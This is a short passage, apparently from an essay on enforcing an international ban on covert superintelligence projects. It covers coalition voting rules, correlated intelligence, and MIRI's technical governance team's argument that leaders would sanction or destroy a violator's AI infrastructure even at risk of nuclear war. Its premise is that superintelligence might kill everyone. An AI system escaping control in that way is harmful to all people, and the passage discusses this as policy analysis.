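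Aambø acknowledges that the votes would not really be independent. If all four members relied on the same American intelligence and always voted together, the chance of responding to a real violation would be 75% under every voting rule. Some members might also vote against a response they considered justified, because they traded heavily with the violator or feared its missiles.

MIRI's technical governance team expects fear to overcome such hesitation. It argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would use sanctions and, if necessary, destroy the violator's AI infrastructure, even at the risk of military retaliation. But such leaders would have little reason to start a covert project themselves, so the threat would be needed mainly against a government that expected to keep control of its AI. If that government had nuclear weapons, the coalition would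 have to risk nuclear war to prevent a disaster that the government did not expect.
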